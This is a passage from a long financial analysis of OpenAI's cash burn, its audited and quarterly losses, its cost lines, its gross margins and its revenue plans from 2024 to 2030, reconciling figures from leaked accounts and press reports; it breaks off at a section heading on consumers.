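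If the July total still holds and OpenAI burns $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, about $193 billion of net burn remains for 2028 to 2030, compared with $97 billion in the February forecast. This calculation combines two forecasts made five months apart, and OpenAI may have changed its plans for the later years. Still, the lower burn expected in 2027 is not much evidence that the whole plan has become cheaper.

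### What the revisions suggest about the next forecast

OpenAI has predicted its revenue fairly well and its spending badly. Its successive forecasts for 2026 make this clear (in billions of dollars):

| Forecast for 2026 | Revenue | Cash burn | Implied spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 29.4 | 8 | 37 |
| September 2025 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| February 2026 | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| December 2026 | 35 | 45 | 80 |

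The revenue forecast from early 2025 now looks about $6 billion too low, which is a good result for a fast-growing company predicting well over a year ahead. Some outsiders were less accurate even though they had more information. In June 2026, Rolfes wrote that reaching $30 billion would take an acceleration in the second half of the year that had "no current data support". OpenAI then had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

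Implied spending more than doubled between the first forecast and the last. Burn rose even faster because it is the difference between two large numbers, spending and revenue. Between February and December, implied spending for 2026 rose by 45% and revenue by 17%, which raised burn by 80%. Burn is hard to forecast for any company that spends far more than it earns, because a modest error in either number can make the forecast badly wrong.

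OpenAI can't choose its revenue, but it does choose how many computing contracts to sign, so a higher burn can reflect a change of plan rather than a forecasting error. Smith notes that the documents from summer 2025 predated OpenAI's latest computing deals, and quotes Altman's view that having too little computing power was a bigger risk than having too much. A company that believes this will tend to spend more whenever it can raise the money. For an investor who has to provide the cash, it makes little difference whether OpenAI misjudged its costs or decided to increase them, because the burn could exceed the forecast either way.

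The revisions have also mostly been for the worse. OpenAI replaced its early 2025 forecast in September and again in February. Both times, the cash outlook worsened for every year from 2026 to 2029. The forecast for 2029 changed especially sharply, from a surplus of $12 billion to a burn of $51 billion.

The surplus OpenAI forecast for 2030 barely changed. It was $41 billion in the first forecast, $38 billion in the second and $39 billion in the third, even though the revenue OpenAI expected for 2030 rose a great deal. Higher costs may have happened to cancel out the higher revenue, or OpenAI may have started from a surplus of about $40 billion and worked out the revenue it would need to get there. The leaked figures don't show which. Either way, the 2030 surplus is the least trustworthy figure in the forecasts, because it is the furthest away and stayed almost the same while the forecasts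 for earlier years changed so much.

OpenAI cut its expected burn for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion, breaking the pattern of upward revisions. Future revisions may not all be upward either, and revenue might again exceed the forecast. But OpenAI missed its February forecast for 2026 by $20 billion within the same year, even though revenue was higher than it had expected. The 2027 forecast leaves even less room for extra spending, since OpenAI needs to triple its revenue just to keep the burn at $40 billion.

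## How much has OpenAI actually lost?

OpenAI's operating loss was $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025, according to the audited accounts that Zitron published in June 2026. It lost about $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the results it gave investors. Excluding stock compensation, as the $14 billion forecast did, the nine-month loss was about $28 billion.

The audited accounts are the best available evidence, but they were leaked. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on the numbers for that reason and expected a stock market listing to bring the final versions within months. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

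For now, outsiders can only check the leaked figures against each other and against older reports. Revenue minus costs equals the reported operating loss in both years, apart from rounding, and the 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion matches the $13 billion OpenAI expected when Fortune covered its forecasts in November 2025.

The $20 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI claimed for 2025 was a run rate, which fits the monthly revenue of close to $2 billion that TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports for the end of that year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* suspects "funky business math" because of the earlier $20 billion claim.

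### Four losses for 2025

Press reports have put OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $8 billion, $21 billion, $38.5 billion and $60 billion. The last three come from different lines of the same accounts. The table shows how they connect, in billions of dollars. The row for interest and other items is the amount needed to make the totals add up. A dash means that Zitron gives no figure.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
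|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 |
| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** |
| Loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants | – | 41.55 |
| Interest and other items | 0.06 loss | 2.12 gain |
| **Net loss** | **8.84** | **60.35** |
| Part assigned to other holders | 3.74 | 21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **5.09** | **38.53** |

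### From $8 billion to $20.9 billion

The Financial Times attributed the $8 billion figure to a person familiar with OpenAI's finances. Gizmodo describes it as the loss without one-time costs, and TechSpot describes it as the loss excluding the accounting adjustment for investors' rights.

TechSpot's explanation can't be right. Subtracting the $41.55 billion adjustment from the $60.35 billion net loss leaves a loss of $18.8 billion. The $38.53 billion figure already excludes the part of the net loss assigned to other holders, so subtracting the adjustment from it would produce a profit of about $3 billion.

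The $8 billion is almost certainly cash burn, since it matches OpenAI's September 2025 forecast of its burn for that year. Two months later, Fortune reported that the company expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025. Revenue then came in as expected, but the accounts show $34 billion of costs. The $22 billion probably covered only what OpenAI would pay in cash, since the company is unlikely to have overspent by $12 billion in the last weeks of the year.

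If so, the operating loss was about $13 billion larger than the cash burn, and most of that gap must be costs that OpenAI recorded in 2025 but didn't pay in cash that year. One of these is stock compensation, which came to more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier, according to The Decoder. If it rose steadily in between, it totaled about $6 billion in 2025.

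Much of the other $7 billion was probably computing costs. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, according to Zitron, although some of that debt may have dated from 2024. Microsoft's computing credits may account for some of the rest.

### From $20.9 billion to $60.4 billion

The $41.55 billion charge for "convertible interests" and warrants makes up nearly all of the next step. An interest here is a stake in a company, but *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese article by 龙 on OpenAI's results for early 2026, mistranslates it as loan interest.

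OpenAI's convertible interests are like the conversion rights of Tern's early investors. American accounting rules required OpenAI to record the convertible interests as liabilities, according to a Financial Times explanation relayed by Gizmodo. A rise in OpenAI's value therefore counts as a loss, as it did for Tern.

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and by June 2026 its latest valuation was $852 billion, according to Garfinkle. The charge is therefore mostly a result of investors' enthusiasm for the company. If OpenAI's value fell sharply while the rights were still outstanding, the same rule would produce a gain, which could shrink its net loss even as the business got into trouble.

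The operating loss and the charge add up to $62.47 billion, about $2.1 billion more than the net loss, so other items must have produced a gain of that size. Zitron describes them as minor factors such as interest income and interest expense, but does not break them down.

OpenAI recorded another charge, of $12.4 billion, in the next quarter, although TechSpot calls the earlier one a "one-time accounting adjustment". 龙 connects the $12.4 billion charge with shares issued to investors and with the creation of the OpenAI Foundation. Such charges can continue while investors hold these rights, but should stop once the holders have ordinary shares instead, because a company does not revalue its own ordinary shares in its accounts.

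### From $60.4 billion to $38.5 billion

The last step reduces the reported loss by $21.82 billion but doesn't change what OpenAI spent. Zitron writes that OpenAI "lowered" its net loss by removing costs, and that the meaning of the equivalent item for 2024 is unclear. The labels in the accounts suggest an ordinary explanation.

A parent company normally includes all of a subsidiary's revenue and costs in its own accounts, even if outsiders own part of the subsidiary. If the parent owns 70% of a subsidiary that loses $10 million, it reports the full $10 million loss, then attributes $7 million to itself and $3 million to the outside owners. Dividing the loss this way doesn't remove any costs.

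OpenAI's accounts assign $17.87 billion of the 2025 loss to "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion to "redeemable noncontrolling interests". Both are stakes held by owners who do not control the business, and the holder of a redeemable stake may be able to make the company buy it back. These owners were probably Microsoft and other investors, because for most of 2025 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business in which they had stakes.

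OpenAI attributed 42% of its 2024 net loss and 36% of its 2025 net loss to other holders, but the leaked figures do not show how it calculated the split. Since the October 2025 restructuring, investors have held shares in OpenAI Group itself, so OpenAI may attribute much less of its future losses to others. In that case, the loss attributable to OpenAI could rise even if the total net loss stayed the same.

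### Which figure answers which question

| Question about 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| How much cash did OpenAI use up? | About $8 billion |
| By how much did the costs of the business exceed its revenue? | $20.92 billion |
| What was the loss after revaluing investors' rights? | $60.35 billion |
| How much of that loss belonged to OpenAI and not to other holders? | $38.53 billion |

Of the four measures, the operating loss best tracks the business from year to year. Zitron's headline says that losses increased nearly eightfold in 2025, and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) repeats the comparison. That is correct for the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion, but most of the increase came from the revaluation of investors' rights. The operating loss rose about 2.4-fold while revenue rose 3.5-fold, so the operating loss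 per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025.

The $8 billion of cash burn is more useful for judging whether OpenAI was about to run out of money, which it was not. OpenAI had about $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, according to 龙, or about five times what it burned that year.

The $14 billion forecast left out stock compensation but included computing that OpenAI did not pay for in cash, so none of the four figures is quite comparable with it. Subtracting the estimated $6 billion of stock compensation from the 2025 operating loss leaves an adjusted loss of nearly $15 billion. OpenAI may therefore have lost as much in 2025 as it forecast for 2026, but the estimate is too rough to be sure.

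### The first three quarters of 2026

Auditors normally examine only annual accounts in full, so the quarterly results for 2026 are less certain than the figures for 2024 and 2025. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, except in the last column.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 | $1.22 |
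| Second quarter | 6.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 13.5 | 10.9 | $1.09 |
| Nine months | 22.4 | 35.1 | 28.0 | $1.25 |

The adjusted loss for the first quarter takes a little work to find. The Information reported an adjusted operating margin of −122%, which means that OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. On revenue of $5.7 billion, that is a loss of about $6.95 billion, as Zitron, in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, also calculates. ("Non-GAAP" means that a measure does not follow the standard American accounting rules.)

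A separate set of figures leads to almost the same result. Documents that OpenAI shared with shareholders put the first quarter's operating loss at $9.3 billion and stock compensation at just over $2.3 billion. Excluding stock compensation, the loss was slightly less than $7 billion.

OpenAI's cash burn for the quarter was $3.7 billion, a figure also given in Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). That is about 65 cents per dollar of revenue, not the $1.22 suggested by the title of The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*.

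In the second quarter, revenue grew only 18% while the operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Wheatley (2026) writes in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* that OpenAI's net loss grew, but the $12.3 billion is an operating loss. It includes stock compensation, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). The net loss would also include any further revaluation of investors' rights, so it could be very different.

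In the third quarter, revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for OpenAI's newer models and its products for businesses. The Straits Times also mentions aggressive price cuts. Higher revenue at lower prices suggests that customers were using OpenAI's models much more.

OpenAI's loss also grew in the third quarter. The $10.9 billion that Dina reported is lower than the $12.3 billion reported for the second quarter only because it excludes stock compensation, which the second-quarter figure includes.

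### Why the loss grew while the margin improved

OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters because revenue grew by a larger percentage than the loss. The total adjusted loss still rose by $0.8 billion, as revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs, excluding stock compensation, rose by $4.1 billion.

Costs had risen by about the same amount, a little over $4 billion, between the first and second quarters. Revenue rose by only $1 billion that time, so the adjusted loss increased by more than $3 billion. The margin therefore improved in the third quarter because sales grew faster, not because OpenAI slowed its spending.

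The improvement also looks smaller over a longer period, because the second quarter was unusually poor. The adjusted loss per dollar of revenue was $1.22 in the first quarter and fell by only 13 cents by the third, although revenue rose by 75%.

OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for all of 2026, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. If its costs rise by another $4.1 billion, its adjusted loss for the quarter will be about $12.4 billion. That would be its largest quarterly loss of the year, at slightly less than one dollar for every dollar of revenue.

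### The comparison with $14 billion

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss is the published figure closest to the measure used in the 2024 forecast, since both exclude stock compensation. By that measure, OpenAI lost $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026. Including the first quarter, it lost about $28 billion, twice the forecast for the whole year. If it lost money at an even rate within each quarter, its loss for the year passed $14 billion in early June.

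Adding the fourth-quarter estimate of $12.4 billion gives about $40 billion for the year, nearly three times the forecast. The true figure could easily be a few billion dollars higher or lower. OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of the year, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by Dina, so costs may rise faster in the fourth quarter than in the third.

Zitron got a similar result from the first quarter alone. He applied that quarter's margin of −122% to OpenAI's revenue goal of $30 billion, which gave a loss of $36.6 billion for 2026. Revenue has been better than that goal, but his estimate of the loss still looks slightly too low.

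About $7 billion of OpenAI's $35.1 billion operating loss for the nine months is stock compensation, so comparing the full loss with the $14 billion forecast would exaggerate how far OpenAI missed it.

The miss happened because OpenAI spent far more than it had planned. Its 2025 revenue was about $1.5 billion higher than the $11.6 billion it had projected in 2024. Research and development cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 龙, while the 2024 projections allowed about $15 billion for training and research over the whole year.

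### Do the two figures measure the same thing?

The forecast and the results may not use exactly the same definition of a loss. The Information calculated the $14 billion from OpenAI's data, and public summaries of its article don't list every cost it included. OpenAI chooses what goes into its adjusted figure, which leaves out "big items like stock-based compensation", according to The Decoder, and may also exclude other costs.

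Any exclusions from the adjusted loss other than stock compensation seem to be small. In the first quarter, the operating loss and the adjusted loss differed by about $2.35 billion, and stock compensation of just over $2.3 billion accounts for nearly all of that. The gap was $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.6 billion in the third. A large new exclusion would probably have made one of these gaps stand out.

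Training is the only cost that could plausibly change the comparison. In 2024, OpenAI showed its investors a measure of profit that left out training. A 2026 loss calculated that way could not be compared with the $14 billion, which included training. But the adjusted loss for 2026 must include training too. After the direct cost of serving customers, OpenAI had $2.2 billion left from its first-quarter revenue, and its other costs apart from research and development were about $2.9 billion. Without any research and development, its loss for the quarter would have been under $1 billion, even counting stock compensation. An adjusted loss of $7 billion must therefore include most of its spending on new models.

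The 2024 results are roughly consistent with The Information having calculated something like an adjusted operating loss. The projections put that year's loss at about $5 billion, excluding stock compensation. The audited operating loss was $8.78 billion. Stock compensation was probably about $1.5 billion in the first half of the year, and if it was similar in the second half, the operating loss without it was about $5.8 billion, which is reasonably close to the projection.

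The forecast was even closer to the $5.09 billion net loss attributable to OpenAI, but probably by coincidence. That figure includes stock compensation and excludes other holders' share of the loss, and nothing in the coverage of the forecast suggests that The Information did either.

The definitions might differ by a billion dollars or two, and an audit could change the quarterly results somewhat, but either change would be far too small to close a gap of $14 billion after only nine months.

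OpenAI has probably also lost more than the $44 billion it projected for 2023 to 2028. Its operating losses for 2024 and 2025 were $29.7 billion, or about $20.5 billion without the estimated stock compensation. Adding the $28 billion from the first nine months of 2026 brings the total to more than $48 billion, not counting 2023. The total would be under $44 billion only if stock compensation in 2024 and 2025 was nearly $14 billion, about 50% more than estimated.

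## Where does the money go?

More than half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to research and development, mostly computing for new models and pay for the people who build them. Serving customers cost less than half as much as research and development. Sales and marketing costs grew fastest, probably because that category includes much of the cost of running ChatGPT for free users.

The audited accounts that Zitron published divide the costs into four lines. The last column shows how much of each line consisted of charges from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

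| Line | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Microsoft's charges, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× | 10.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **12.48** | **34.00** | **2.7×** | **17.21** |

Revenue grew 3.5-fold in the same year, so sales and marketing was the only line that outgrew it.

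Microsoft's charges made up 51% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of spending went to a group of related companies that includes Microsoft and SoftBank, according to 张. OpenAI therefore seems to depend on Microsoft a little less than it did, although Microsoft probably still supplies most of its computing.

### What each line contains

The accounts do not break the four lines down further. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. It attributes $8.9 billion of this to computing, $4.6 billion to staff, $1 billion to data and the rest to offices and administration. The data figure includes payments to human experts and the cost of practice environments in which models learn to carry out tasks.

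The audited figure was $4 billion higher than the estimate. If Zitron is right that Microsoft's $10.59 billion charge was for training, part of the difference must be computing, because that charge alone is larger than the estimate for all research computing. The estimate also left out the cost of buying other companies, part of which OpenAI may have counted as research.

Accountants assign staff pay according to the work people do, so it appears in all four lines. Pay for engineers who train models counts as research, pay for those who keep ChatGPT running counts as a cost of revenue, and pay for lawyers counts as administration. The estimate by Sevilla and colleagues implies total pay of about $7.7 billion, including $6 billion in shares. They assigned 60% of it to research only because research used about 60% of the computing, so the division is a guess.

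Cost of revenue should include the inference that paying customers use and the share of revenue that OpenAI gives Microsoft. Reports usually put this share at 20%, though neither company has confirmed it, and 20% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $2.6 billion. But Microsoft also pays OpenAI about 20% of what it earns from its search engine, Bing, and from selling OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Leaked payment figures described by The Decoder imply that OpenAI paid Microsoft a net $870 million in the first nine months of 2025, or perhaps $1.3 billion over the full year.

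Sales and marketing covers advertising, sales staff and, probably, the inference used to answer free users' questions. Free use can count as marketing because it is a way to find paying customers. Friar says the free version of ChatGPT "drives broad adoption".

### Most "training" is research

Only a small part of the training budget pays for the computation that produces a finished model. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, but only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The other 90% paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that OpenAI never released.

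Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they divided the computation each released model needed by the realistic speed of the chips, then multiplied the resulting hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip. Final runs came to about 23% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, so the pattern isn't limited to very large budgets. About 40% of the MiniMax figure comes from one video model whose training cost is very uncertain.

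If the 10% share still held in 2025, OpenAI's final runs that year cost around $1 billion. In that case, releasing fewer models would save little, and OpenAI would have to do less research to cut its training bill substantially.

The balance between research and inference spending has shifted from year to year. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. The 2024 inference figure comes from OpenAI's reported margin. The 2026 figures are forecasts. The inference forecast is from the research firm Sacra, and the training forecast is from the plan The Decoder described in February.

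| | Research and training | Inference | Research and training as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 2025 | 8.9 to 10.6 | 8.8 | 50% to 55% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 32 | 14.1 | 69% |

In 2025 spending on inference caught up because customers used the models more than OpenAI had expected. The February plan then raised spending on research and training far more than spending on inference. It assigned training nearly $440 billion, about two-thirds of the $665 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing through 2030. Most of the planned spending is therefore for future models and doesn't depend directly on how much customers use the current ones.

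### Three margins for the same year

Press reports have put OpenAI's 2025 margin at about 70%, 43% and 33%. The 43% figure comes from the audited accounts, where subtracting the $7.5 billion cost of revenue from revenue of $13.07 billion leaves $5.57 billion. The same calculation gives 28% for 2024, as Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* also found.

The Information reported an adjusted gross margin of 33%, against a target of 46%. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, so it is surprising that this margin is lower than the audited one. A 33% margin implies $8.8 billion of direct costs, $1.3 billion more than the cost of revenue in the accounts.

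Free users are the most likely explanation. The Information, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, reported that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for free users. PitchBook (2026) puts their cost at about $2.9 billion and treats it as part of the 33% margin.

The audited cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, is too small to include inference for all users, even before adding Microsoft's share of revenue. The numbers fit much better without free users. Inference for paying users ($4.5 billion) and the revenue share ($1.3 billion to $2.6 billion) total $5.8 billion to $7.1 billion, which leaves a plausible amount for customer support, payment fees and other direct costs.

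Some of the missing inference spending seems to be counted under sales and marketing. The Information first reported that OpenAI had spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024, but later figures implied more than $1 billion for the same year. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that only the larger figure includes inference for free users. The audited total of $1.11 billion matches that larger figure. Stock compensation could explain some of the difference, but it seems less likely to explain the rise to $5.73 billion in 2025.

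Microsoft's charges are the main evidence against this explanation. Only $527 million of them were recorded under sales and marketing. If that category included $4 billion of inference for free users, other suppliers must have provided about $3.5 billion of it, while Microsoft served most of the paying users. OpenAI does rent computing from other companies, but it would be strange for free and paying users to be split so neatly between suppliers.

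OpenAI may have counted some free use as research. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, citing an earlier leak, put OpenAI's inference on Azure at $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In the later leak, OpenAI recorded only $6.57 billion of Microsoft's charges as cost of revenue or sales and marketing for the whole year. If both leaks are accurate, OpenAI must have recorded more than $2 billion of Azure inference as research and development. Some of that could be free use, but much of it could be genuine research, since researchers run models to test them and to generate synthetic data.

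The audited margin therefore probably leaves out most of the cost of free users. Sales and marketing is the most likely place for OpenAI to record that cost, but this is less certain.

The 70% figure is a "compute margin", which counts only the cost of inference for paying users. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports that it rose from about 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. Spending $4.5 billion on inference for paying users would give a margin of 66% for 2025, which fits those figures well. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription.

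| Measure for 2025 | Result | Costs it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin (October) | About 70% | Inference for paying users |
| Audited gross margin | 43% | Inference for paying users, Microsoft's revenue share and other direct costs |
| Adjusted gross margin | 33% | Inference for paying and free users |
| Audited margin after also subtracting $4 billion for free users | 12% | All of the above |

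The last row bears on a public argument about whether OpenAI loses money each time someone uses its products. Zitron had long maintained that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. Obsolete correctly points out that the accounts he published contradict this. But it also says that OpenAI makes "far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve", even with hundreds of millions of free users. That is an overstatement if the 43% margin excludes most of those users. OpenAI's revenue probably covered the cost of serving everyone in 2025, but only by about 12 cents on the dollar.

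The adjusted margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the audited margin rose from 28% to 43%. Both figures can be correct if OpenAI served paying users more efficiently while the cost of serving free users rose much faster than revenue.

OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion. 张 describes this as a fall from 2025, while The Decoder describes it as a rise from 33%. 张's comparison is the better one with the full year because it uses the cost of revenue to calculate both margins. The 33% may be either the adjusted margin for 2025 or the margin for the first quarter of 2025, when OpenAI was much smaller.

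### Why costs outran the 2024 plan

In 2024 OpenAI expected to spend about $10 billion on training in 2026. By February 2026 it expected to spend $32 billion. The like-for-like increase is probably somewhat smaller, because the 2024 plan listed another $5 billion for research separately. The February plan divides computing only into training and running models, so its training figure should include research. On that basis, the budget slightly more than doubled, from $15 billion to $32 billion.

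OpenAI had already begun to raise its spending plans in 2025. Its September forecast showed revenue growing faster than expected, but the cost of developing models and other data center expenses growing faster still, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029*. OpenAI chose most of this increase in spending, because serving ChatGPT's customers doesn't require it to run more experiments.

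OpenAI had less control over the cost of inference, which quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. Demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded expectations, so OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices, according to The Decoder. At that year's revenue, it needed to keep direct costs to $7.1 billion to meet its 46% margin target, but it spent about $8.8 billion.

Anthropic later had the same problem. According to Sacra, it blamed the fall in its adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A company that orders too little capacity in advance has to pay whatever suppliers charge for what is left. OpenAI has chosen to risk paying for machines it can't use instead. Fortune reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity to cover unexpected demand.

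Salaries were not the main cause of OpenAI's losses. The 2024 plan budgeted $2 billion for personnel in 2025, and estimates by Sevilla and colleagues imply that OpenAI paid slightly less than that in cash. Paying employees in shares added about $6 billion to the audited costs, but the $14 billion forecast excluded share-based pay.

OpenAI spent more on data than it had planned, but the amounts were small by its standards. It spent about $500 million in 2024 and expected the cost to fall. Instead, it spent about $1 billion in 2025, partly because newer training methods need experts to write and grade difficult tasks.

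The 2024 plan also assumed a gross margin of 67% by 2028, and OpenAI later set a goal of 70% for 2029. By February 2026 it expected only 52% to 67%. The forecasts for 2026 of $14.1 billion in inference costs and $30 billion in revenue would have left a margin of 53%, near the bottom of that range but well above the first quarter's 39%.

### Why cheaper computing hasn't lowered the bill

Each unit of computing keeps getting cheaper and more useful. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). The same amount of computing power could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

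But people also use far more of it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases total consumption because people find more uses for it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Terra model by 20% and that of another model, Luna, by 80%, according to 张. Customers have to use Luna five times as much for it to bring in the same revenue, yet OpenAI's total revenue rose sharply that quarter.

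Each answer also takes more computation than before. A larger model generally does more calculations for every token, the fragment of a word that models read and write. A model that reasons before answering also produces many tokens that the user never sees, and an agent that works for an hour may produce far more tokens than a chatbot does in a conversation. If the cost per token falls by three-quarters in a year but the average answer takes four times as many tokens, each answer costs the same as before. If people also ask twice as many questions, the total bill doubles.

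Generating video takes even more computing power. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million videos with OpenAI's Sora 2 in late 2025, and that the computing cost around $250 million, or nearly 80 cents per video. They expect Sora brought in very little revenue.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The analysis is informal, and the two numbers are hard to compare directly. If demand for one company's models grew tenfold in a year, its cost per token would have to fall by 90% to keep its inference bill the same.

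OpenAI's own researchers add to the demand. Their use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The entry values this use at the prices customers pay, which are probably higher than OpenAI's costs. Still, every agent a researcher runs takes up capacity that OpenAI could otherwise sell or use for training.

This growth has outweighed the savings. OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic also spent heavily, with nearly $10 billion going to computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The main difference is that it had much more revenue than OpenAI to pay for this. Its revenue that quarter was close to $17 billion, according to *OpenAI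 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

### What drove up spending in late 2026

According to 杨, The Information's December report attributed OpenAI's rising cash burn mainly to large computing contracts and hardware development. The hardware includes a custom AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and a consumer device. 信報's *OpenAI據報預計今年燒錢速度加快至450億美元* (2026) links the faster spending to competition with Anthropic, and 界面's *OpenAI据悉预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元，远高于年初预期* (2026) adds infrastructure construction. All three articles draw on recent reporting about the same forecast, so they do not independently confirm one another, and none breaks down the spending by item.

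Computing was probably the largest item. The February plan allowed about $46 billion for training and inference in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing that year. If OpenAI's computing costs tripled again from the $18 billion to $19 billion estimated for 2025, they would reach $53 billion to $58 billion, which is $7 billion to $12 billion more than planned. That would explain part of the roughly $25 billion increase in OpenAI's implied spending for 2026 after February. Developing a chip and a consumer device is expensive, but neither is likely to account for all of the rest.

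Some of the cash probably paid for things that have not yet appeared as costs in the accounts. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, about $3 billion less than its adjusted operating loss. To reach $45 billion for the year, it has to burn about $41 billion in the other three quarters. That is about $8 billion more than its adjusted losses for those quarters, which total about $33 billion using the earlier estimate for the fourth.

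OpenAI may have bought equipment, paid for computing in advance or settled bills from earlier quarters. Equipment and prepaid computing would add to the operating loss in 2027 as OpenAI used them, but the old bills would not.

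## Where is $100 billion of annual revenue supposed to come from?

OpenAI now expects to pass $100 billion in annual revenue in 2027, two years earlier than it told investors in 2024. At the time, it expected about a quarter of that revenue to come from products that did not yet exist. In its February 2026 plan, just over half of revenue comes from consumers and nearly all the rest from businesses and developers. Since then, sales to businesses have grown faster than sales to consumers and now make up more than half of revenue.

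### The 2024 and 2026 plans

The 2024 plan projected revenue for 2029, and the February 2026 plan, as The Decoder describes it, projected revenue for 2030. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 plan for 2029 | Share | February 2026 plan for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | 55 (all of ChatGPT) | 55% | 150 | 53% |
| ChatGPT and other products for businesses | Probably in the line above | – | 70 | 25% |
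| Developers (API) | About 20 | 20% | 47.5 | 17% |
| New products, including hardware in the 2026 plan | Nearly 25 | 25% | 15 | 5% |
| **Total** | **100** | | **282.5** | |

The $20 billion for developers is the remainder after subtracting the other two lines from the $100 billion. Siegler describes it as nearly a quarter of the business, about the same share as in 2024, after several years in which developer sales would grow more slowly than the rest. The total for 2030 is the sum of the four lines, and it looks plausible because OpenAI's previous forecast for that year was about $200 billion and nearly all the revenue it added in February was for 2028 or later. In July OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast to $350 billion, but the coverage does not break that figure down by product.

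New products fell from a quarter of planned revenue to a twentieth in the later plan, partly because OpenAI had already launched some of them. For example, it now sells agents and a research assistant mostly through ChatGPT subscriptions and business contracts, so their revenue probably appears under those headings. The later plan is easier to believe in this respect, since most of the revenue would come from products customers already buy.

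### Consumers

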